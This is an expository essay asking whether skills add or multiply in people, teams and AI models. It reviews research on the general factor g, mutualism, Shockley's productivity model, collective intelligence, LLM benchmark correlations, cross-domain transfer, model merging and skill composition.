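Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, and can produce both an insight and an absurd mistake within the same area. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there are a great many possible goals and environments. Someone could list and weight them and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible model could give a very different score. The two argue that a brilliant result on an IQ test therefore doesn't prove that a system is strong overall, and a bizarre error doesn't prove that it is weak, just as optical illusions don't prove that people are stupid.

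The argument is stronger for the size of a gap than for its direction. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The method affects only whether GPT-5 comes out twice as good or 66 times as good. Such clear cases may be common, since *GIM* (2026) finds that models with high overall ability tend to do well in most of its seven categories. However, *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites a set of four benchmarks on which a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation before reasoning models arrived and 64% afterwards.

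Goldfeder and colleagues would drop generality as a goal. They argue that people only seem general because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is a wonderful chess player by human standards but a poor one compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of those, so real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything humans do and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills.

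The argument for specialisation is that resources are finite, so a system that covers more tasks has fewer for each. It also draws on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every problem, and on the observation that training on several tasks at once can make a system worse at some of them. On this view, different AIs should predict protein structures and fold laundry.

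The theorem, however, covers all conceivable problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. Science, strategy and economics have a lot in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks together can help. They also accept that a broad system can send each question to a specialised part of itself. A user would still see one system with many skills. A single score based on learning speed would also need weights, because a system might learn chess in an hour but never learn carpentry, and somebody would have to decide how much each counts.

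Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more willing to compare intelligence across different skills. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a brother who composes better music and a sister who writes better novels. They say there is no obvious way to tell which is smarter, but if he were better at one thing and she were better at two thousand, it would be a little silly to insist that they were equally intelligent.

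Chilson and Schwitzgebel could answer that the count depends on where one skill ends and the next begins, since someone could divide music into two thousand parts. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument, which is that they need only predict that AIs will surpass humans at skills of immense practical importance, without assigning anyone an exact level of intelligence. That is hard to fault as a way of thinking about danger, but it only supports ranking AIs above individual humans. A system could be better than every individual at two thousand things and still achieve less than all of them working together.

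*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes an approach that doesn't need a single overall score. Evaluators would give the same tests to an AI system and a sample of people, then report how the system ranks among those people on each of ten mental faculties. One system might be below the median on a few faculties, and another in the 99th percentile on all ten. The evaluators would still have to combine test results within each faculty, but they wouldn't have to decide how much memory counts relative to reasoning. Even if a system beat everyone in the sample on every faculty, this would show only that it could match each person's abilities, because the tests compare it with individuals rather than with people working together.

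## Do abilities add or multiply in people and in teams?

Psychologists have compared people with one another for more than a century, and with groups for almost as long. Most of their evidence is about which abilities tend to occur together, and much less is about what abilities achieve in combination. These two questions are easy to confuse.

### Why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others

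In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this pattern holds across populations and cultures, and that one statistical factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in a set of tests. Psychologists call this the general factor, or *g*. Versions of *g* derived from sets of tests that researchers put together independently correlate with each other at more than 0.95, so *g* is not an artefact of one particular set.

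Psychologists disagree about why abilities such as vocabulary and reasoning are correlated. Spearman proposed that they draw on a single resource, a kind of "mental energy", much as a car's acceleration and top speed both depend on its engine. Later writers suggested that the shared resource is processing speed or a particular brain network.

Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that the correlations don't require any such resource. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent processes, and each test uses a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 processes, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A statistician who analysed the scores would find a *g*, even though nothing in this mind is general.

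Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, starts with abilities that are separate but help one another to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow harder explanations and so gets better at reasoning, and a child who reasons better can work out more new words from context. As *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains, van der Maas borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other. For an ability *xᵢ*:

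rate of growth of *xᵢ* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ*/*Kᵢ*

The first term is how the ability would grow by itself, at a speed set by *aᵢ*, until it levels off at *Kᵢ*. The second term is the extra growth it gets from every other ability *xⱼ*, where *Mᵢⱼ* is the strength of that effect.

Mutualism is the only one of the three explanations in which abilities reinforce each other, and its equation shows how large the effect could be. Growth stops when *xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*. Suppose every ability would reach a level of 1 by itself, and each ability helps every other with a strength of 0.05 (a made-up figure). With two abilities, each ends up about 5% higher than it would alone. With eleven, each ends up at 2, with sixteen at 4, and with twenty at 20, while with twenty-one growth never levels off.

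That large a gain from breadth depends on every ability helping every other. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* (2024) points out that the links in such a network can be sparse, weak or one-way and still produce the correlations between abilities. If each ability helped only two or three others, adding more abilities would soon stop making much difference. Human abilities level off, so the links in people must fall well short of those needed for explosive growth.

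There is some direct evidence for mutualism. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017), Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those who began with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and better reasoners improved more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted the changes better than a single common factor did. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019), Kievit, Hofman and Nation found the same in 227 children aged six to eight, tested three times. They also showed by simulation that such data could have favoured the other models if those had been true.

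These studies only observed people, so something unmeasured, such as a good school, could have raised both abilities. They also cover only two abilities. If abilities keep feeding each other, the correlations between them should get stronger as children grow up, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) pooled 408 studies and found that the correlations rise with age. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) followed 17,979 American children from kindergarten to fifth grade and found no clear trend in the strength of *g*. Instead, the part of each score that was specific to one subject grew. In mathematics, the weight of the specific ability rose from almost nothing at kindergarten entry to 0.41 in fourth grade. That fits an older theory that children invest a general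 ability in whatever they study.

### What the correlations can't show

Even if psychologists settled where *g* comes from, they wouldn't know whether skills add or multiply. A correlation between two abilities shows whether people who have one tend to have the other, not what someone with both can do. Skills in chemistry and statistics could be perfectly correlated across people, yet someone with both might solve only as many problems as the two skills would solve separately. The skills could also be uncorrelated and still multiply, because some problems need both.

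Mutualism is a theory about how abilities grow, so it predicts that a person who learns many things will end up better at each. Whether that person then gains more from combining those abilities on a particular problem is a separate question.

Bardach and colleagues tested something closer to this by asking whether general ability helped a child more when the child was also strong in the specific subject. If the two multiplied, their interaction would be positive. Of 34 estimates, 23 were significantly negative, six were positive and five were indistinguishable from zero. Most were small, and the largest was −0.21. So in these tests, a strong specific skill more often made up for weaker general ability than increased the benefit of general ability. Mathematics was a partial exception, with a positive interaction up to first grade and a negative one from third grade. However, these are school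 tests on a statistical scale, and a different scale could change the size of the interaction and even its sign.

### Do the correlations weaken at high ability?

Spearman also thought that the correlations were weaker among more able people, a pattern now called Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If the general factor is weaker among the most able people, their brilliance at one thing would be weaker evidence of brilliance at others, which matters when extrapolating from *g* to a superhuman mind.

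Blum and Holling's meta-analysis supports him. It found an effect that was nearly constant over a hundred years of data, though not large. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* (2021) reports on 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, divided by their scores on a verbal test. A single factor accounted for 43.6% of the variation in seven other tests among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. Bardach and colleagues also found that *g* counted for slightly less at higher levels in 26 of their 34 estimates.

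Some researchers doubt that the effect is real. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages seven, nine and ten. The general factor was stronger in the less able half at every age, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed by simulation that illness, low motivation or trouble with the language could produce the pattern. A child who is ill on the day of the exam does badly on everything, which makes the correlations among low scorers look stronger.

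On balance, the correlations probably weaken a little, but they remain strongly positive among able people. None of these samples is evidence about minds outside the human range.

### Shockley's argument that research output is a product

The best-known case for multiplication in human work comes from William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor. While managing a research group at Bell Labs, he collected the publication records of scientists at national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven. Most had published very little, and a few had published far more than average. He proposed an explanation in 1957. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the textbook *The Science of Science*, sets it out in detail.

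To publish a paper, a scientist has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, have the determination to submit the paper, and make the changes that the journal wants. Failure at any of the eight steps means no paper. If *p*₁ is the chance of getting past the first step, and so on, then the number of papers *N* is proportional to the product:

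*N* ∝ *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆ × *p*₇ × *p*₈

A scientist who is twice as good as a colleague at three of the steps, and equally good at the rest, will publish eight times as much. One who is 50% better at all eight steps will publish about 26 times as much, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6.

The product also explains why output is so uneven. Imagine 256 researchers, one for each possible way of scoring either 1 or 2 on eight factors:

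| | Factors multiply | Factors add |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest output | 1 | 8 |
| Median output | 16 | 12 |
| Average output | 25.6 | 12 |
| Highest output | 256 | 16 |
| Share of all output from the top nine people | 19.5% | 4.4% |

The researchers' abilities are the same in both columns, but multiplying them turns modest differences in ability into a long tail of very productive researchers. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. The logarithm of output should therefore follow a bell curve, which means that output itself should follow a lognormal distribution. A lognormal distribution does fit the publication counts of more than three million authors in a database of scientific and technical literature from 1969 to 2004.

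*The Science of Science* goes on to say that small improvements at every step can combine to "exponentially enhance productivity". The word is used loosely here, since with eight fixed steps output grows faster than in proportion to skill, but not exponentially. Adding more steps can only reduce the number of papers, although it widens the gap between strong and weak researchers, as adding fields did in the model of integration.

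A lognormal curve is also weaker evidence than it looks, because other processes produce long tails. A scientist with an early success gets grants, students and a well-equipped laboratory, which make the next success easier. In 2016, Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues used this cumulative advantage to explain skewed productivity in 229 datasets with 633,876 observations, from fields including research, entertainment, sport and manufacturing. By that explanation, a star need not have started out better at anything. Publication counts are also a crude measure of a person's contribution, since in some fields a laboratory technician can be named on hundreds of papers.

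A proper test of Shockley's model would measure the eight abilities separately and check whether their product predicts output better than their sum. The closest large-scale test looks at two other factors.

### Ability and motivation

Management textbooks often say performance equals ability times motivation. The reasoning resembles Shockley's, because a brilliant employee who makes no effort achieves nothing, and neither does a keen one with no ability. *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability* (Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues, 2018) tested the formula with original data, or fresh analyses of it, from the researchers behind earlier studies. It covered 40 samples with 8,507 people, across work, training and laboratory tasks.

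A model that predicted each person's performance from ability plus motivation had a correlation of 0.56 between predicted and actual performance. Adding the product of the two raised it to 0.58. Of the variation that the full model explained, ability accounted for 60%, motivation for 31% and their product for 9%. If the two multiplied, ability should matter much more among motivated people, but the slope relating ability to performance was 0.22 at low motivation, 0.24 at average motivation and 0.25 at high motivation. In 67 separate analyses, the slope rose noticeably with motivation in 23, fell noticeably in 17 and hardly changed in 27.

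Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues objected in 2021 that the method attributes to the sum variation that really belongs to the product. They imagined two people, one much stronger than the other, who are both too absorbed in a video game to lift a barbell. Both lift nothing, so strength can't contribute on its own. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues, in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*, replied that people with no ability don't get hired and people with no motivation quit or get fired. They also applied the test their critics preferred to 69 datasets, and the product was not significant in 90% of the analyses.

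Both sides have a point, because an additive rule closely approximates a product when the factors vary over a narrow range. Suppose performance is ability times motivation, and each is either 8 or 12. The four possible results are 64, 96, 96 and 144. The best additive rule predicts 60, 100, 100 and 140, so it is never off by more than 4 and captures 98% of the variation. If each is instead either 0 or 20, the same multiplication gives 0, 0, 0 and 400, and the best additive rule captures only two-thirds of the variation.

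Employees' scores cover a narrow range, because employers have already turned away the people who would score near zero. Van Iddekinge and colleagues therefore make a good case that adding is accurate enough for choosing among job applicants. But we can learn little from their data about what happens when one factor is close to zero, which could easily be true of an AI system that is strong in some skills and very weak in others. Many of the studies also used supervisors' ratings. If those ratings rose by the same amount each time output doubled, factors that multiply to produce output would appear to add.

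### Expertise seldom carries over

The evidence collected in *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) suggests that experts in one field have little head start in others, even if abilities are positively correlated. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart cases. Radiologists, who spend their careers searching images for small abnormalities, are no better than anyone else at finding Wally in a picture book. Only previous experience with a keyhole surgery simulator predicted how well surgeons performed on it, and their years of practice didn't. People who had studied economics answered everyday questions about the economy no better than people who hadn't.

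Expertise can even be a handicap when the rules change. When experimenters changed the rules of bridge, the better players had more trouble adapting. Expert accountants struggled more than novices to apply a new tax law that replaced one they knew well.

This is compatible with *g*. Someone who learns chess quickly may well learn law quickly too, which would make the two skills correlated across people who had studied both, even though learning chess doesn't teach anybody law.

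One experiment that Kilov describes bears on the idea that broad knowledge helps when a person spots a mechanism from another field. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. The participants had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. When the experimenters presented the story as part of a memory task and didn't mention that it was relevant, three of 15 people found the solution. In other versions, where they gave people a hint to use the story, between 76% and 100% found at least part of the solution.

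Fifteen people is a tiny sample, but in another version without a hint, only 35–43% succeeded. Each participant had both pieces of knowledge, acquired within minutes of each other, yet most failed to put them together. Having skills in one mind therefore doesn't guarantee that they will be combined. The results with a hint are more encouraging about the value of broad knowledge, because they suggest that people have trouble noticing the connection rather than using it. A system that checked every problem against everything it knew might notice far more connections.

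Kilov argues that human expertise is mostly a large stock of specialised patterns, and he selects cases that support this view. He accepts that transfer between distant fields happens, as when physicists found the same inverse square law in gravity and electricity. Such transfer seems uncommon, and people usually need to know a lot about the second field to manage it.

### Do groups have a general intelligence of their own?

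In 2010 Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues asked whether groups, like individuals, have a general intelligence factor, or *g*. Their article in *Science*, *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, reported two studies with 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups solved puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first study, with 40 groups of three, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in performance, similar to the figure for individuals.

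The researchers called the factor *c*, for collective intelligence. Its correlation with how well those groups later played draughts against a computer was 0.52, compared with only 0.19 for the members' average intelligence. In the second study, with 152 groups, *c* had a correlation of 0.28 with performance on a design task. Across both studies, *c* correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence, at 0.15. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions in faces, and in groups that shared the talking more evenly.

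Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed this in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017). In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that turn-taking and the number of women in a group made no difference. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined the data from Woolley's experiments and later ones. They concluded that a general factor explained little of the performance on many tasks, and that a few groups that made little effort could create the appearance of one. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues responded with data from 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how group members worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did.

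The larger dataset makes it likely that some groups are generally better than others, partly because of how they work together. That supports treating integration as something that varies from team to team. But *c* has the same limitation as *g*. It shows only that groups good at one thing tend to be good at another. The group with the highest *c* could still do no better than its best member working alone.

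### When diverse groups beat the best individuals

In *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated problem solvers looking for the highest number on a ring of 2,000 random numbers between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths, such as 2, 5 and 11, and moved ahead by one of them whenever this led to a higher number. In a group, each solver started from where the last one had got stuck, and the search ended when none of them could find a higher number.

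In one version, groups of the ten best individual solvers reached 92.6 on average, while groups of ten picked at random reached 94.5. The best solvers tended to have similar step lengths and so got stuck in the same places. The random group was more likely to include a solver that could take the next step. This is integration rather than pooling, since each solver builds on the others' partial progress.

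Hong and Page also proved that a randomly chosen group of solvers will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the best individuals, if the group and the pool of candidates are both large enough. They assumed that every solver sometimes gets stuck short of the best answer, but that wherever one gets stuck, another kind of solver can make progress.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised this theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She found an error in it and argued that the corrected version had hardly any content. In a large enough pool, the best individuals are all copies of the single best solver, so the theorem compares one solver with a group that, by assumption, can always get unstuck. Patrick Grim and colleagues examined the simulation in 2019. It used a ring of random numbers, on which being good at one problem hardly helps with the next. When they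 made neighbouring numbers similar, so that problems had some structure to learn, groups of the best solvers often did better than diverse groups.

The theorem is therefore poor evidence that diversity beats ability in general. But weaker solvers can still beat better ones who all fail in the same way. If two solvers each fail on 20% of problems, independently of one another, they both fail on only 4%, whereas any number of copies of a solver who fails on 10% all fail on the same 10%. Everyone in Hong and Page's model also recognises a better answer at once and hands over work without effort, which real colleagues don't.

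### The burden of knowledge

Scientists could once cover several fields, but few do now. The economist Benjamin Jones explains why in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Each generation inherits more knowledge than the last, so newcomers have to learn more to reach the frontier. They can study for longer or learn a narrower field, but if they choose a narrower field, they need colleagues who know the rest.

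Jones tested these predictions on inventors with US patents in the last quarter of the twentieth century. The age at which they first patented something rose by about 0.6 years per decade, their probability of moving to a different field fell by about 6% per decade, and their teams grew by about 17% per decade. Teams writing research papers also grew. Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi analysed 19.9 million papers in 2007 and found that the average team in science and engineering had grown from 1.9 authors in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. *Productivity of a Scientist* reports, from a study of 53 million authors, that the average scientist's name appeared on about two papers a year throughout the twentieth century. The total number of papers divided by the number of scientists fell, however, because more people were sharing each paper.

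Jones's argument is probably the best reason to expect an advantage from a machine with every speciality. People specialise because a lifetime is short, but a system that can absorb the literature of every field doesn't have to. Its advantage over a team still depends on how well the team combines its members' knowledge. The growth in team size that Jones documents shows that people need each other's expertise, but it doesn't measure how well they combine it.

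### Unusual combinations and broad scientists

If important discoveries come from joining distant fields, the most influential papers should contain unusual combinations of knowledge. Uzzi, Satyam Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on 17.9 million papers in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013). For every pair of journals in a paper's references, they compared how often the pair occurred with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random. A paper counted as conventional if its typical pair was very common and as novel if its most unusual pairs were rare, so it could be both. They defined a "hit" as a paper among the 5% most cited in its field and year.

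| | Few unusual pairs | Some unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Less conventional overall | 2.05% hits | 5.33% hits |
| Highly conventional overall | 5.82% hits | 9.11% hits |

Papers that placed a few unusual combinations in otherwise conventional work were the most successful, and were nearly twice as likely as the average paper to be hits. Teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to write such papers.

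People often cite the study as evidence for combining fields, and in one sense it is. We can also use its table to check whether the effects of novelty and conventionality add or multiply. From a base hit rate of 2.05%, novelty alone adds 3.28 percentage points and conventionality alone adds 3.77. Papers with both should have a hit rate of 9.10% if the effects add and about 15% if they multiply. The actual rate is 9.11%, so the effects look additive when measured in hits per hundred papers. However, these are properties of reference lists rather than people's skills, and good scientists might be more likely to write papers with both. Citations also measure attention as much as value.

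Studies of researchers suggest a trade-off between breadth and specialisation. In *Prominent but Less Productive* (2017), Erin Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko studied almost 900 scientists at American research centres and their 32,000 articles. Those who did more interdisciplinary work received more citations but published fewer papers. Florenta Teodoridis, Michaël Bikard and Keyvan Vakili (2019) used the collapse of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment, because it suddenly exposed Western mathematicians to a great deal of unfamiliar work. Specialists did better in fast-changing areas, where keeping up took deep knowledge, while generalists did better in slow-changing ones.

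None of this compares one broad person with a team of specialists who have the same skills between them. The closest human comparison is a study of American comic books, *Superman or the Fantastic Four?* (2006), in which Alva Taylor and Henrich Greve measured success by the comics' value to collectors and counted the genres their creators had previously worked in. When creators had worked in few genres, teams were more likely than individuals to produce a great success. But an individual who had worked in about four or more did better than a team whose members had worked in the same number between them.

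That is what we would expect to see if skills were super-additive when one person had them all. Selection could also explain it, because publishers are more likely to keep offering new genres to unusually talented writers, who would have done well anyway. And one person can write a whole comic, while many of the problems that Jones's inventors work on can no longer be solved by one person alone.

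## Do skills strengthen each other inside one AI model?

Researchers can test whether one skill strengthens others in an AI model by retraining the model with some of the training data added or removed. They can't do the same with people, because nobody can raise the same child twice, once with mathematics lessons and once without. AI models should therefore offer better evidence than people do about whether skills strengthen each other, although much of the published work still only looks at which test scores are correlated.

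### Benchmark scores rise together

Developers compare language models, the programs behind chatbots, on standard tests called benchmarks. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) examined the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found that every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. The average for people is usually 0.45 to 0.50.

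Other researchers have since done similar work with different models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026) both used scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors rather than one dominant one, and interpreted the three as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

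| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the statistical methods differ, and they also depend on the tests. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models tasks of the kind that psychologists give people, and the largest component explained only 39%. Two working-memory tasks that correlate at 0.32 in people correlated at just 0.08 in the models. A percentage may be high partly because popular benchmarks resemble one another.

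Even a very high percentage doesn't show that one skill helps another. A model's score on each test might depend only on its size and on something peculiar to that test, with no skill affecting any other. If size accounted for three-quarters of the variation in every score, any two tests would correlate at 0.75. With 12 tests, the largest factor would then explain (1 + 11 × 0.75) ÷ 12, or 77%, of the variation, which is almost what Zhu found.

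Real models have a lot in common with the imaginary ones. Training a larger model on more text usually improves its performance in many subjects at once, because the text covers them all, and different companies use much of the same text. Krakauer points out that models aren't independent of each other, unlike the people in a psychologist's sample. Companies design each model to improve on the last, so later models tend to be better than early ones at everything. Companies also know which benchmarks their customers look at.

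Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of model size. Across 19 reasoning and language tasks, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the score that a model's size would predict on each task. He argues that the dominant factor in such studies largely reflects size, and he criticises the "capability vectors" of Ruan and colleagues (2024), which were extracted from benchmark scores to predict performance on new tasks, for the same reason. But 0.48 is as high as the typical correlation in people. Size explains some of the pattern, and the rest could come from better data, better training methods or skills that help each other.

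Companies now seldom publish the size of their best models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead, using scores from July 2026. The largest factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 complete sets of scores, the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change. The adjustment may also remove too much, because if skills had started to reinforce each other in newer models, adjusting for release date would remove some of that effect.

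*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, all skills depend on one underlying ability, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the skills are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, a general component explained about half of the variation in scores, and there was a weak second component. Models that scored high on the second component were good at computer tasks with many steps but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of them were versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title.

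Anthropic had concentrated on coding and multi-step tasks, but this didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI treats that as slight evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is only slight because the second component was barely distinguishable from noise, and a company's priorities can affect a model in many ways. Telling the two worlds apart requires changing the training and measuring the effect.

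### Does training in one field help in others?

If transfer is strong, a broad model has an advantage even on problems that need only one skill. Suppose a chemistry model solves 10 problems that need only chemistry, and a statistics model solves 6 that need only statistics. If learning each subject raises performance in the other by a tenth, a model trained on both will solve 11 chemistry problems and 6.6 statistics problems, for a total of 17.6 instead of 16.

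Learning from computer code seems to improve a model's skill with ordinary language. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained on text alone with models also trained on code. Adding code improved scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and on general knowledge by up to 4.2%. These gains are useful but far short of a doubling, whereas performance on code itself rose about twelvefold.

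Whether training a model on mathematics improves its other skills depends on the training method. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In *reinforcement learning*, it tries to solve problems itself, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 existing models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other fields. The researchers then used each method separately to train the same model, which had 14 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning also improved other skills, while supervised fine-tuning often made the model lose some of its existing abilities.

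They found that imitation had changed the model's internal representations and word choice much more than reinforcement learning had. This suggests that reinforcement learning transfers better partly because it does less damage. It may also teach habits, such as checking an answer, that are useful in any subject.

Training in one field doesn't help a model equally in all others. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained models on six kinds of problem. The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science when trained on problems from other fields, but they improved much at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when trained on problems of the same kind. Mathematics, code and science are common in the text that models first learn from, so the training may have drawn out knowledge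 the models already had, which would make transfer weakest in the fields they know least about.

### Skills that need simpler skills first

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) constructed a case in which breadth is decisive. A small neural network is given a row of 64 zeros and ones. In each of four simple tasks, it must determine whether the number of ones in four particular positions is odd or even. Each task has its own four positions, and the network must learn which ones they are. A harder task is to determine the same thing for all 16 positions together.

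When the researchers trained 40 networks on the hard task alone, none learned it within two billion examples. When they mixed in the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 learned it, most with fewer than 200 million examples. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that already has the four simple answers only needs to combine them, so it doesn't have to search the larger space.

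In this example, a model trained only on the hard task would have been useless, and learning more tasks needed less training than learning one. But here simpler skills helped with a harder one that contains them, which doesn't show that naval history helps with organic chemistry. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a large body of text. In real fields, people who want a narrow system can often include the simpler skills it needs and leave out the rest.

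### When skills interfere

A model has a limited number of parameters, and a change that improves one skill can damage another. This is easy to see in *model merging*, where researchers try to combine the abilities of existing specialist models in a single model.

Dou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SuperAI*, did this with 15 specialist models in fields such as law, medicine, physics and coding. They left a general "host" model unchanged and added a small network that adjusts its internal signals. The network learned partly from correct answers and partly from the specialists' internal signals, which the researchers first translated into the host's format.

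As the number of specialists merged into a host model rose from one to 15, scores fell by an average of 7.7 points. The average covers four fields (mathematics, safety, law and physics) and three host models with roughly three billion parameters each. With two earlier merging methods, scores fell by 12.8 and 13.4 points. Adding a chemistry specialist would leave the law score unchanged if skills simply added without interference, and would raise it if they strengthened each other.

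However, merging still raised the three hosts' average scores across all 15 fields, by 5.1, 7.5 and 9.9 points. A host lost part of its gain from the law specialist as other specialists were added, but it gained in other fields at the same time. Code was an exception, with scores falling by about 10 to 11 points on every host. On a separate test of general knowledge, the hosts kept 88.6% of their original performance.

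Training on the correct answers alone, without the specialists' signals, produced between a quarter and half of the gain. Interference among 15 specialists in a small host is also weak evidence about a very large model that learned everything together. Dou and colleagues found that hosts with seven or eight billion parameters could absorb 12 specialists and still improve reliably, compared with seven to nine for smaller hosts. Some of the interference may therefore come from the hosts' limited capacity.

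These experiments suggest that related skills often help each other a little, that a harder skill may depend completely on simpler ones, and that unrelated skills can interfere with each other. In the mutualism model of human abilities, breadth has explosive effects only if nearly every ability helps nearly every other, and none of the experiments comes close to showing that.

### Can models combine the skills they have?

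Two skills can be super-additive even if neither improves the other, as long as the model can use them together on a problem that needs both. Researchers call this combined use composition.

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal gave a theoretical reason to expect larger models to be better at combining skills in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They assume that understanding a piece of text takes several skills, drawn at random from a long list. As models grow, they make fewer errors in predicting text. If the remaining errors are spread over random combinations of skills, the models must be getting better at combinations as well as at individual skills. Under these assumptions, a model ten times larger, with training data to match, handles sets of 2*k* skills as well as the smaller model handles sets of *k*.

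Simple arithmetic shows why doubling is plausible, though it is not their proof. If a model succeeds at each skill 90% of the time, independently, it gets two skills right together 81% of the time. If its error rate halves, so that it succeeds at each skill 95% of the time, it gets four skills right together about 81% of the time.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, turned the idea into a test called *Skill-Mix* (2023). It picks *k* skills at random from a list of 101, such as metaphor, self-serving bias and simple logical deduction, and asks a model to use all of them in a few sentences about a random topic, such as gardening. A list of *N* skills has *N*! ÷ (*k*! × (*N* − *k*)!) possible sets of *k* skills, where *N*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *N*.

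| Skills in each set | Possible sets from 101 skills | With 100 topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 10,100 |
| 2 | 5,050 | 505,000 |
| 3 | 166,650 | 16.7 million |
| 4 | 4.1 million | 408 million |
| 5 | 79.2 million | 7.9 billion |

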